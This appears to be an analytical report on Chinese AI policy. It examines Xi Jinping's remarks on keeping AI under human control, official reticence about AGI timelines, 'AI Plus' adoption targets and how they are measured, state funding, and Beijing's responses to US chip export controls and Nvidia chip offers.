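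Xi went further in his Shanghai speech, calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" and saying AI must always remain under human control (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official English version). In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. He had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. Because he raised the subject with colleagues as well as foreigners, it is harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

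What he fears is less clear. The Chinese term 失控 can describe a system that behaves unpredictably, and Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers use the term. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group connects the change in tone to the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem.

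The speech also comes closer than any of the other statements to mentioning human-like AI. In the official English, Xi asks "How to get along with thinking machines?", which suggests that such machines already exist. The Chinese is "当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？" The bilingual text in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026) translates the opening more closely as "when machines begin to think", which leaves open when that happens.

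Xi also compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called for it to be a "trusted tool". Those comparisons fit a policy of diffusion. But the speech also refers to getting along with AI, which people would not say of a steam engine. This is slight evidence that Xi does not think of AI only as another useful industrial technology.

### No official date for AGI

English-language coverage doesn't show any senior Chinese official giving a date for AGI. An official may have done so in Chinese without foreign reporters noticing, but they would probably have noticed a prediction from Xi or Li. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes official Chinese statements as more cautious than the American debate, in which people argue about arrival dates almost daily.

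Officials sometimes use the term "general-purpose AI". In June 2023, soon after the Politburo had started using it, the vice-minister of science Wu Zhaohui spoke of the technology's "opportunities and challenges", according to National Business Daily's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023). In February 2026, Li Qiang told a State Council study session to plan ahead for new technologies and "pathways", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). The Five-Year Plan included development paths for general-purpose AI a month later, but Li's published remarks do not specify what his pathways were meant to achieve.

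Deployment, unlike AGI, has a timetable. In August 2025 Huo Fupeng of the NDRC's innovation centre called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use, as reported in Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). This difference is weaker evidence about officials' beliefs than it looks, because they can influence how many factories adopt AI by 2027 but cannot order a scientific breakthrough by a certain year.

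The Chinese government avoided the subject even when the US government raised it. In September 2026, President Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry had good reason to be polite, since the two governments agreed that same day to set up a formal AI dialogue.

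Some analysts infer AGI ambitions from speeches that do not mention AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo "presupposed AGI ambitions", and takes the Party's phrase "new generation AI" to include general intelligence. By the same reasoning, almost any call for frontier research would count as a sign of AGI ambitions, even if the leader making it had never thought about AGI.

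### What public speech reveals about belief

Repetition makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Wang's formula about applications pulling innovation repeated one the State Council had used 18 days earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official is 1.5 times as likely to call for putting applications first if the expectation reading is correct as if it is wrong. Five independent calls would then give a combined ratio of about 7.6 and raise a probability of 50% to 88%. If all five speakers were repeating one agreed line, the ratio would still be 1.5, and the probability would rise only to 60%.

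Official language also changes slowly. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how similar Xinhua's April 2025 summary was to earlier Party messages, despite the changes in the technology. It did not mention language models, agents or general-purpose AI. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, came from an older school of research on computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner concludes that leaders did not want to emphasise the newer subjects to an external audience, and perhaps not in their own thinking either. The choice of lecturer is better evidence of their thinking than the summary, because it shows whom they wanted to learn from.

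Even so, outsiders know little about what happened at the session. These sessions last about two hours, according to ChinaTalk, but the public gets only a summary of a page or two. Beijing does not publish its internal assessments of AI. The summary could have been the same even if Xi had received a forecast of AGI by 2030 the week before.

Xi told the Politburo that China must "face disparities head-on", acknowledging that it was behind in some areas. This admission deserves more weight because it is unflattering. It supports the constraint reading a little, since it shows that he saw the gap as a problem, not as a harmless result of different priorities.

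Leaders' choice of guests is weaker evidence of their views than their own statements. Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on the draft Government Work Report in January 2025, and Xi met Liang and other business leaders in February. The official accounts cover the economy and private companies and include no exchange about AGI, whatever the founders' own aims.

Readers should also check that a quoted speech took place. ChinaTalk's "China's Mythos Moment" is scenario fiction and describes invented speeches, so a line from it isn't evidence of what anyone in Beijing has said, only of what its writer finds plausible.

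### Scholars who doubt the American emphasis on superintelligence

Chinese scholars and advisers discuss the American debate more openly than officials do, but they do not speak for the state. Jiang Yuhao criticised Trump's new term in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect*, as summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang argues that renaming AI does nothing about three problems:

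- Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, but productivity has hardly improved outside the technology sector.
- Skilled workers know things they cannot put into words, so models that learn from text struggle with complex physical work.
- A few large companies direct research towards replacing workers and watching them, when it could make workers more capable.

Jiang instead proposes open models that small firms and frontline workers adapt to their own trades, which is close to AI Plus. The productivity argument is serious, though Ding's work on electricity suggests that large gains can take decades to appear. The claim about skills is weaker, because Jiang says current models can do only repetitive work such as editing documents and summarising meetings, which was out of date by October 2026. The complaint about large companies is about who controls AI, and it would matter even more if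 superintelligence were near.

Liu Yongmou, another scholar, makes a more basic objection in an article on the "complex faces" of general-purpose AI. Liu argues that researchers have no agreed definition or measure of it and that its promoters oversell it. Liu advises policymakers to examine the promoters' claims carefully and find a path suited to China. An official who took this advice might well fund research on general-purpose AI but refuse to set a date for achieving it.

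Other commentators argue for China's strengths but say little about whether AGI is possible. Huang (2025), in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, describes the country's path as "from 1 to 10, not 0 to 1", meaning that it develops inventions instead of originating them. The State Council had asked for "from zero to one" discoveries only weeks earlier, so Huang's slogan does not summarize official policy. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, who often meets officials from the NDRC and other ministries, applies Mao's idea of encircling the cities from the countryside to a plan for spreading Chinese AI abroad.

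Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, told National Business Daily after the October meeting that China should not become absorbed in pure theory and competing over model size. He would start with advanced manufacturing and then move to connected cars, where road data can improve the systems. His reasons combine two of the readings: he thinks real uses produce better technology, and he wants to put "limited resources" (有限资源) where they create value quickly. The second reason would matter less to a planner with unlimited chips and money.

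Advisers have also lobbied for a national effort to build AGI. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, used his seat on the country's main political advisory body to propose that China treat AGI as the modern equivalent of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", Mao's programme to build nuclear weapons and reach space. Three years later the Five-Year Plan called only for officials to explore paths to general-purpose AI, far less than he wanted.

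## Sector and local plans and the spread of AI in use

After the State Council issues a policy, ministries, cities and state-owned companies have to show that they are carrying it out. Their plans for AI Plus contain far more numbers than the Opinions do, but these numbers are weak evidence of how many people and firms in China use AI or what they gain from it.

### Plans for energy, manufacturing, education and software

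The NDRC and the National Energy Administration published an early sector plan, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other central bodies completed their *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) in December 2025 and posted them in January. The education ministry and four partners published an *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) in April. In October MIIT added a plan for software companies, which the trade site ChinaTechNews describes in *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

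| Sector | Deadline | Main numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2027 | At least 5 specialised large models in deep use; at least 10 demonstration projects; 100 application scenarios; 100 technical standards |
| Manufacturing | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose large models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 100 datasets; 500 application scenarios; 1,000 benchmark enterprises |
| Education | 2030 | None in the statement of goals |
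| Software | 2028 | AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies; 100 flagship agents |

Most of these targets count things that officials can commission, select or publish. A benchmark enterprise is a company that others are supposed to copy, so MIIT can reach its target by choosing 1,000 companies, well under 1% of China's larger manufacturers. An application scenario is a particular task for AI, such as finding faults on a production line. Five hundred scenarios could be 500 small pilots or 500 practices common across whole industries.

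The software target is closer to a measure of use because it covers more than 20,000 companies, but a company can install a platform that its programmers rarely open. The education ministry wants deep integration of AI and teaching to have "basically taken shape" by 2030. Statistics could not easily exaggerate progress toward that goal, but the ministry could hardly fail to meet it.

None of the numerical targets depends on a model much better than those of 2025. In the manufacturing plan, MIIT does look further ahead by supporting work on high-end training chips and new laboratories for brain-inspired intelligence and world models, but it sets no number or date for either.

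Beijing has more direct control over the companies it owns, because the central leadership or its departments appoint their bosses. SASAC, the agency that supervises these companies, has published about 100 benchmark uses of AI in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (November 2026). Groups led by state companies have assembled more than 1,000 "high-quality" datasets, and the companies have built over 100 models for particular industries.

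The word "high-quality" needs some caution. CAICT, a research academy under MIIT, tested the industry datasets of several central state companies and found missing details, repeated content, narrow sources and material unrelated to the business. *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), CAICT's yearly review of the AI industry, reports these findings and calls data quality a bottleneck for industry models. SASAC may have counted different or newer datasets, but the number of datasets alone doesn't show whether they are good enough to train a useful model.

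### How Chongqing set its targets

Chongqing, a southwestern municipality with more than 30 million people, has set local versions of the national percentage targets. In December 2025 it set targets of 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027, with the 70% target due a year ahead of the national one. On 31 July 2026 the city published a longer plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), with a target of more than 90% by 2030, the same as the national one.

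Chongqing's December 2025 action plan is much more specific than the Opinions. It assigns every task to named offices. For example, the urban management bureau shares the work on city services, and the agriculture commission is responsible for smart farms. The executive vice-mayor chairs the group that coordinates the work, and the city's development and reform commission runs the group's office.

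The city also changed how it assesses managers of its state-owned companies. AI spending normally lowers a company's profit, which makes its managers look worse at their yearly assessment. Under the plan, assessors treat AI spending that qualifies as research funding as if it were profit. Managers can then invest without hurting their assessments or needing a subsidy from the city. The rule also gives them a reason to describe ordinary software purchases as AI research.

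The city's July 2026 plan has 13 indicators. Chinese planners call an indicator "expected" if the government hopes to reach it largely through the market, and "binding" if the government commits to meeting it. A selection of the indicators shows what the city could and could not yet measure.

| Indicator | 2025 level | 2030 target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power the city can schedule | 30,000 petaflops | 150,000 petaflops | Expected |
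| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 | Expected |
| Combined "AI+" scenarios | 30 | 200 | Expected |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | Expected |
| Penetration of smart devices, agents and similar applications | Blank | 90% | Expected |
| Illegal information in training data | Blank | At most 5% | Binding |
| Model output that passes content checks | Blank | At least 90% | Binding |

Chongqing's plan leaves the 2025 level for penetration blank, so the public cannot tell how far the city has to go. At the end of the plan, the city promises to build a system for monitoring key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements, which means it set its targets of 70%, 80% and 90% before it had a system for measuring them. The only two binding indicators concern content control, which suggests that officials would get into more trouble for a model that produces forbidden text than for slow adoption.

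Other targets are easier to check because inspectors can visit the sites. By 2030 Chongqing wants 50 "future factories", 50 "future schools", 30 "future hospitals" and 15 "future nursing homes" that use AI. The city would still have to decide how much AI a site must use to qualify.

Other provinces are setting similar goals. Jilin, in the northeast, also promised an adoption rate above 90% by 2030, according to Yicai's *吉林：到2030年新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90％* (2026). Jilin and Chongqing have very different economies, so their identical targets look more like copies of the national figure than forecasts of local demand.

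### How targets steer officials

In a September 2025 essay, *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, the Carnegie researcher Sheehan describes a process of "call-and-response", in which officials respond to the central government's signal with whatever project is within their power.

Responses to the 2017 national AI plan varied widely. A branch of Beijing's police bought person-tracking software for 2.75 million yuan. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Sheehan thinks many such projects were wasteful individually but together sped up the industry's development. He watched both that campaign and Internet Plus up close, but concedes that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from growth that was already under way.

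This system works even when a target cannot be measured, because its purpose is to get officials to act. But it also rewards officials for counting generously. An official who reports 72% looks better than one who reports 35%, and if the rate has no definition, both may be reporting honestly. The easiest ways to raise the rate are to count more products, to count devices whether or not anyone uses their AI, or to leave out the groups that use AI least.

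Officials have some reasons not to inflate their figures. Chongqing's penetration target is only "expected", so they have less to fear from missing it than if it were binding. Inflating the figures is also risky because the local rate could fall suddenly if Beijing later introduces a common definition. But as long as Chongqing and Jilin can each choose what to count, they can report higher rates without falsifying anything.

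### What the penetration rate could count

The State Council does not specify the numerator or denominator of the penetration rate. The numerator could be devices, people or firms, and the denominator could be all devices, the whole population or the firms in certain industries. Geopolitechs translates the term as a "usage rate", which implies that people have to use the product, not merely own it. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether the targets covered the six priority fields or the entire economy. Their answers differed, and most said the text was unclear.

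Chinese officials have written precise definitions of technology adoption before. *关键任务指标*, an annex to an earlier plan for 5G mobile networks, defines personal penetration as the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population, and sets a target of 85%. It defines industry penetration as the share of large and medium-sized firms that use 5G in production or operations, and sets a target of 45%. Anyone with the data could check whether these targets were met.

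AI devices now have a partial definition. In May 2026 MIIT and other departments introduced a national standard, GB/Z 177-2026, that grades how intelligent an AI device is and describes how to test it, according to CCID, another research institute under the ministry. Officials could count only devices above a certain grade towards the target. They would still need a denominator and a separate test for agents, which are programs.

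Whether an ordinary smartphone with an AI assistant qualifies makes an enormous difference. MIIT's Wei Wei said that shipments of smart devices, including AI phones and computers, passed 100 million in the first half of 2026, as reported in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The technology site DoNews puts China's monthly mobile internet users at 1.281 billion that September. A rough calculation shows the range of possible results:

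1. At the pace of early 2026, companies would ship about 400 million AI devices in 2026 and 2027 together.
2. If each device went to a different mobile user in China, the 400 million devices would reach about 31% of users.
3. If any smartphone that can run an assistant counted, all 1.281 billion users would qualify, or about 91% of a population of 1.4 billion.

Devices sold before 2026 would raise the first result, while exports and people who buy both a phone and a computer would lower it. China would struggle to reach 70% by 2027 under a strict hardware test, but has already passed the 2030 target of 90% under the loose one.

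A third possibility is to count people who regularly use AI. The China Internet Network Information Center has surveyed internet use since 1997, and its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) covers generative AI and small firms. The State Council could have tied its target to such a survey. Sheehan thinks the State Council's choice of an unmeasurable target shows that the target is "more gestural than actual".

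### Official counts of use by firms

In late 2026 two government bodies gave very different figures for business use of AI. The NDRC put the penetration of AI in "key industries" above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). A few days later Global Times reported Wei's figure of just over 30% for AI adoption among manufacturers "above the designated size", an official category for larger firms.

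The NDRC's figure concerns industries, whereas China's 70% target concerns smart devices and agents, so the figure does not show that China has beaten the target a year early. English readers could easily think it does, because two different Chinese terms are both often translated as "penetration rate". The target is for 普及率, and the NDRC's figure, as quoted in Economic Information Daily's *从“用得上”到“用得好”* (2026), is for 渗透率.

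The two figures can both be correct. Imagine an industry in which 100 large firms produce 80% of the output and 900 small firms, all the same size, produce the rest. If all the large firms and 200 of the small ones use AI somewhere, then 30% of firms have adopted it, and those firms produce about 84% of the output. A statistician could report either number, but neither measures how much of the work AI does. The NDRC has not explained its method, so this is only one possible explanation.

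Economic Information Daily reports that robots did nearly a quarter of the picking at a logistics centre in Tianjin during the November shopping festival. A survey of firms would count the centre as one adopter, without showing that people still did about three-quarters of the picking.

The NDRC is still working out what to count as an application. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng promised a guide to classify application scenarios, according to Caijing's *健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). More than 30 national pilot bases now test AI applications and turn the successful ones into standards for other firms. One in Jinan, for industrial software, plans 20 demonstration scenarios. The planned guide and the pilot bases suggest that many uses are still at the demonstration stage.

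### Evidence from outside the government

Private research provides a weak check on the official counts. The market research company IDC found that more than 60% of China's leading firms had begun to bring generative AI into core processes such as research, customer service and marketing. IDC gives no sample size or method, and leading firms are likely to adopt AI sooner than others. According to Yicai's summary, an October 2026 white paper by the consultancy Deloitte concluded that AI had entered companies but not yet their core value chain. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, since a company could use AI in customer service without changing how it makes its main product.

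Data on the volume of use are more impressive. Cloud companies measure it in tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. CAICT expected outside customers to use about 2,000 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in 2025, while IDC counted 114 trillion for 2024. That would be an increase of more than 16 times, although the two organisations may not have counted in the same way. IDC also reports that the business use it tracks grew nearly 20-fold in a year.

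Tokens are a poor measure of how many people or firms use AI. An agent working through a long task can use far more tokens than a person asking a short question, so the total can multiply while the number of users barely changes. Most of the growth may also be in work that has little to do with factories. More than half of the calls in CAICT's data were for text processing, role-play, assistants, search, coding and marketing.

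| Measure | Figure | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in key industries | Over 80% | NDRC | No published definition |
| AI adoption by larger manufacturers | Over 30% | MIIT | Share of firms; no published test for adoption |
| Generative AI in core processes | Over 60% | IDC | Leading firms only; no sample size |
| Tokens on public clouds in 2025 | About 2,000 trillion | CAICT | Outside customers; partly a forecast |

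There is less evidence about households. DoNews reports that the number of people using dedicated AI apps rose by 82.1%, but it does not give the total number of users. Shipments of AI phones show what people bought, but not whether they use the AI.

### Measured effects on productivity

Beijing wants AI in wide use mainly because it expects higher productivity, so the effect on output matters more than any adoption rate. The available evidence consists almost entirely of individual success stories. CAICT collects several in its review:

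- Some carmakers used AI to simulate how air flows around new designs. More than 94% of the simulations came within 3% of wind-tunnel results, ran 10 to 100 times faster and cost 60% less per run.
- An appliance maker let AI choose the settings for 85 moulding machines. Their overall effectiveness, a measure that combines running time, speed and quality, rose by 30%.
- UBTECH trained its humanoid robots in a car factory and made them about 25% more efficient at moving goods.

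These gains are plausible and useful, but CAICT doesn't name most of the companies, and none of the examples includes a comparison with similar factories that didn't use AI. UBTECH's result compares its robots with earlier robots, not with human workers, so a robot could become 25% more efficient and still be slower than the person it is meant to replace.

A gain that is large for one process can be small for the whole company. Baowu, the world's largest steelmaker, uses AI to control a furnace from the mixing of ingredients to the removal of slag. SASAC's planning chief, Dai Xi, says the system produces economic gains of tens of millions of yuan a year. That amount would matter to a single steel plant but would barely show in Baowu's accounts.

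A convincing national estimate of AI's effect on productivity would compare many firms before and after they adopted AI with similar firms that had not, and would include the cost of software, chips and training. The official adoption figures come with no such estimate, so it is reasonable to hope, but not established, that AI Plus is raising China's productivity.

### Singer's prediction of failure

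Scott Singer predicted in September 2025 that the programme would not work. Singer compared it with Internet Plus, during which investors created an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year and local governments had money to spend. Chinese AI start-ups' share of global equity funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. But by early 2025, venture funding for these start-ups had fallen by nearly half in a year, and local governments were deep in debt.

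Singer also thinks AI is harder to put into use than mobile payments or food delivery. Those services already worked when the state began to promote them, so companies mainly needed money to attract users. A hospital may need months or years to fit AI to medical procedures, regulations and existing computer systems. Singer expects most projects to stall without investors willing to wait that long.

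His argument is strongest on the kind of work that AI Plus is supposed to change. Similarly, Bai Runxuan, an analyst at a consultancy linked to CCID, wrote in China Electronics News in January 2026 that investors liked models and chips and customers wanted applications, but China lacked companies in between that could turn an industry's knowledge into reliable agents. Officials evidently see the same gap, since MIIT's manufacturing plan includes support for service companies that "understand AI and know industry".

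Singer's case relies too heavily on the supply of venture capital, which he treats as close to decisive. Token use multiplied in 2025 despite the shortage of start-up funding, because large cloud companies could sell existing models to customers who needed little help to write, search or program with them. A lack of venture capital is a more serious obstacle to the difficult projects in hospitals and factories, and the growth in token use is not evidence that those projects are going well.

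### Sheehan's two cases

Sheehan makes the pessimistic case in more detail. He cites figures showing that fiscal revenue fell from about 25% of China's GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Investment in Chinese AI companies peaked in 2021, at about $25 billion in 974 deals, and fell to $8.6 billion in 510 deals in 2024. The total for 2025 had reached $5.7 billion by early September. Many investors also felt burned by the government's treatment of technology companies between 2018 and 2023, and Sheehan doubts that a new slogan will win them back.

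Sheehan's total is hard to reconcile with Singer's figure of $4.7 billion for the second quarter of 2025 alone, which would leave only about $1 billion for the rest of the period Sheehan covers. Sheehan warns that investment data vary greatly between sources, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than either figure.

The state companies that Beijing can most easily mobilise are not known for technical talent. In early 2025, they and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. Sheehan quotes the newsletter ChinAI, which soon afterwards described the results as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

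Sheehan gives several reasons for optimism. Richer places such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong still have money, and most of the important experiments will happen there. China's factories are close to its robot makers, so engineers can test and improve products quickly. The policy also lets officials experiment with less fear of punishment. Some helpful measures cost very little, such as opening public data or encouraging judges to let companies train models on copyrighted work.

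Sheehan leans towards pessimism. He thinks a policy of this kind has most of its effect in about two years, and he doubts that this one has enough money behind it. He still sees a decent chance that AI will spread through China's economy within five to ten years, perhaps faster than in the United States. If it does, he expects the reasons to be an economic recovery, easier technology and persistent entrepreneurs.

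Results so far partly support both sides. Chongqing's rule on state-company profits is the kind of low-cost measure the optimists hoped for. But the city also tells its officials to seek national money for good projects, and the abridged action plan it published contains no budget. This fits the account of local governments with more instructions than money, though the missing budget is weak evidence because Chinese plans often omit one.

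MIIT's 30% would be a better test if the ministry published a figure for 2025 measured the same way, because a rise from 10% would count against Singer's argument, while a rise from 28% would support it. Sheehan expects the policy to have most of its effect in the two years ending in August 2027, so it is also too early to call it a failure.

Rapid adoption would not show that AI Plus had caused it, because better and cheaper models would have attracted many customers without any policy. A fairer test would compare industries or cities that received early support with similar ones that did not. That comparison is very difficult because there is no common measure of the penetration rate, so each place can define success in its own way.

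### What implementation says about AGI

The plans leave little doubt that deployment is a real administrative priority, because officials have assigned tasks to offices, changed how they assess managers and opened pilot bases. But all three readings of AI Plus predict this, so it doesn't show which one is right.

Chongqing's plan for 2026 to 2030 also covers general-purpose AI. The city repeats the national call to explore technical paths to general-purpose AI and puts the theory behind it first in a list of research priorities. It wants its Chongqing General AI Research Institute to develop systems that can generalise across fields, learn and evolve on their own, and make decisions driven by values. This is clearly more ambitious than software with many uses, which supports the view that the meaning of "general-purpose AI" has moved closer to AGI.

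The same institute is also supposed to apply its technology to emergency response, medicine, education and transport. This fits the coexistence reading, but it would also fit if the city mainly wants useful products and has adopted the latest national phrase. Chongqing's officials will probably feel more pressure to deliver applications, because the city's 13 indicators include targets of 200 scenarios, 5,000 datasets and 1,000 AI companies but no measure of progress towards general-purpose AI.

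## Public money, chips and computing power

Chongqing could add general-purpose AI to its research priorities while spending almost nothing. Money and advanced chips are scarcer, and giving them to one project leaves less for others, so how Beijing divides them should be better evidence of its priorities. Economists call this revealed preference, an idea the American economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 when he proposed studying what people want through the choices they make.

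We can infer a government's preferences from its choices only if it had real alternatives. Since 2022 the best American chips have mostly been unavailable to China, so its low spending on training clusters is weak evidence of what it prefers. But in 2025 and 2026 Washington let Nvidia offer China several chips, and Beijing had to decide whether to take them.

Several groups with different aims also shape Beijing's decisions. Some officials want customers for Chinese chip makers, some worry about security, and technology companies want as much computing power as they can get. A decision may therefore show only which group prevailed, not what Xi expects from AI.

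### State funds for technology

Three large national funds buy shares in technology companies.

| Fund | Start | Size | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third phase of the national chip fund ("Big Fund III") | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | The semiconductor supply chain |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | AI companies, especially young ones |
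| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | Announced March 2025, launched that December | Aims to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years | Start-ups in AI, quantum technology, hydrogen storage and similar fields |

These sums cannot simply be added together, because the chip fund is an investor in the AI fund, and the guidance fund's trillion yuan is mostly money that Beijing hopes local governments and private investors will provide.

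Only the smallest of the three funds is specifically for AI, and the chip fund is nearly six times its size. The guidance fund is an unlikely way to pay for a race to AGI because it runs for 20 years and its rules limit a single investment to 50 million yuan (about $7 million), far too little to train a frontier model.

Banks are lending more too. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Paul Triolo reports that some large Chinese banks are aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies. Small and medium technology firms already owed 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025. Loans suit a company that sells robots or factory software and can make regular repayments, but they are a poor way to fund research that may earn nothing for ten years.

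### Chinese and American investment

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. In June 2025, Bank of America forecast that AI spending in China would total 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) that year. The American figure is five to six times as large, but the two banks may have counted different things, and the Chinese figure is a forecast.

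The money also comes from different sources in the two countries. Bank of America expected the Chinese government to provide up to 400 billion yuan, more than half of the total, and the big internet companies to provide about $24 billion. The American figure is company money. The spending gap between Chinese and American companies is therefore much wider than the gap between the national totals, and the Chinese state makes up part of the difference.

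China's lower spending may reflect weak expected revenue as well as strategy. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption at scale, but companies also invest less when they expect to earn less. Graylin wrote for Asia Society that he found at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that Chinese customers will pay for AI video but spend little on text models and general assistants. A company with such customers would hesitate to build a huge cluster even if it believed in AGI and could buy the chips.

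The state could in principle fund what companies will not. The gap of roughly $400 billion a year is about 2% of China's GDP, more than its official defence budget. A government convinced that AGI would be decisive this century might accept that cost, but it could not spend the money well without better chips.

Spending by Chinese companies seems to be rising fast. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough for Nvidia to sell to China. At list price the order would cost over $35 billion, almost as much as China's major cloud providers invested in all of 2025. Cards like these are better suited to running models than to training the largest ones, so the order is mainly evidence of demand for everyday use.

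### How export controls limit training

To train a frontier model, developers divide one enormous calculation among thousands of chips, which exchange results continuously for weeks. American export controls make this harder at four points:

1. Exporters need a licence to send China finished chips above a certain performance.
2. They also need one for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips quickly enough to keep them busy.
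3. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and on foreign factories that use American technology make it hard for Huawei and other Chinese designers to produce equivalents.
4. Since November 2026, the controls have also covered chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet.

Engineers at the July conference described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the international leaders. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models, but a much less effective way to make each answer cheaper. Scarce chips therefore make deployment more expensive too, so scarcity alone would not necessarily push a government from training towards everyday use.

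The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from training strong models. JPMorganChase notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips. But Graylin found that most frontier training still depended on hardware in the class of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies used through partners abroad.

American policy on chip exports has changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its best chip until late 2024. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026. The head of its export control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear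 Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In November 2026 the same bureau tightened the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing companies from avoiding the controls through data centres in third countries. The law firm's guide Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

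- Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because the bureau fears that buyers there will pass them on.

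The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 would reach the threshold. A frontier training run needs many times that. If the bureau enforces the rule strictly and grants few licences, Chinese companies will lose the route they have relied on most for their best models.

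### What Beijing did when it could buy

The Chinese government turned away most of the advanced chips it could have got. A government should have taken every one of them if it expected AGI soon and thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.

| Date | Chip on offer | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | H20, a weakened chip made for China | Questioned Nvidia about security and discouraged purchases |
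| September 2025 | RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip | Told companies to stop testing it and cancel their orders |
| November 2025 | All foreign AI chips | Banned them from new data centres with state funding |
| First half of 2026 | H200 | Held back imports |
| July 2026 | H200 | Agreed to limited purchases, mainly for training |
| August to November 2026 | H200 | Let in about 10,000 each for several companies |

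China's refusals of Nvidia chips in 2025 are fairly weak evidence about AGI. The H20 was much better at running models than at training them. The RTX Pro 6000D was a workstation chip that companies could adapt for AI, and several had planned to buy tens of thousands of them, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Early reports overstated the scope of the order to stop buying it. Bloomberg corrected *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) after the *Financial Times* removed its claim that the order covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips.

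The November ban covered every data centre that had received any state money. Regulators told those less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Global Trade Alert's database entry, *China* (2025), gives no end date for the ban. If the government had wanted its own data centres to train the strongest possible models, it probably would not have limited them to weaker chips.

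The 2026 offer of Nvidia's H200 chips was a better test, because Chinese chips could not match the H200 for training. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but in May Nvidia still had no revenue from them. In July the Chinese government told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some. The companies had to say how many they needed and why, and the total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A single large data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips, which are more powerful.

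Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August. That is more than enough to match the computing used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Running for three months at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H200s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4.

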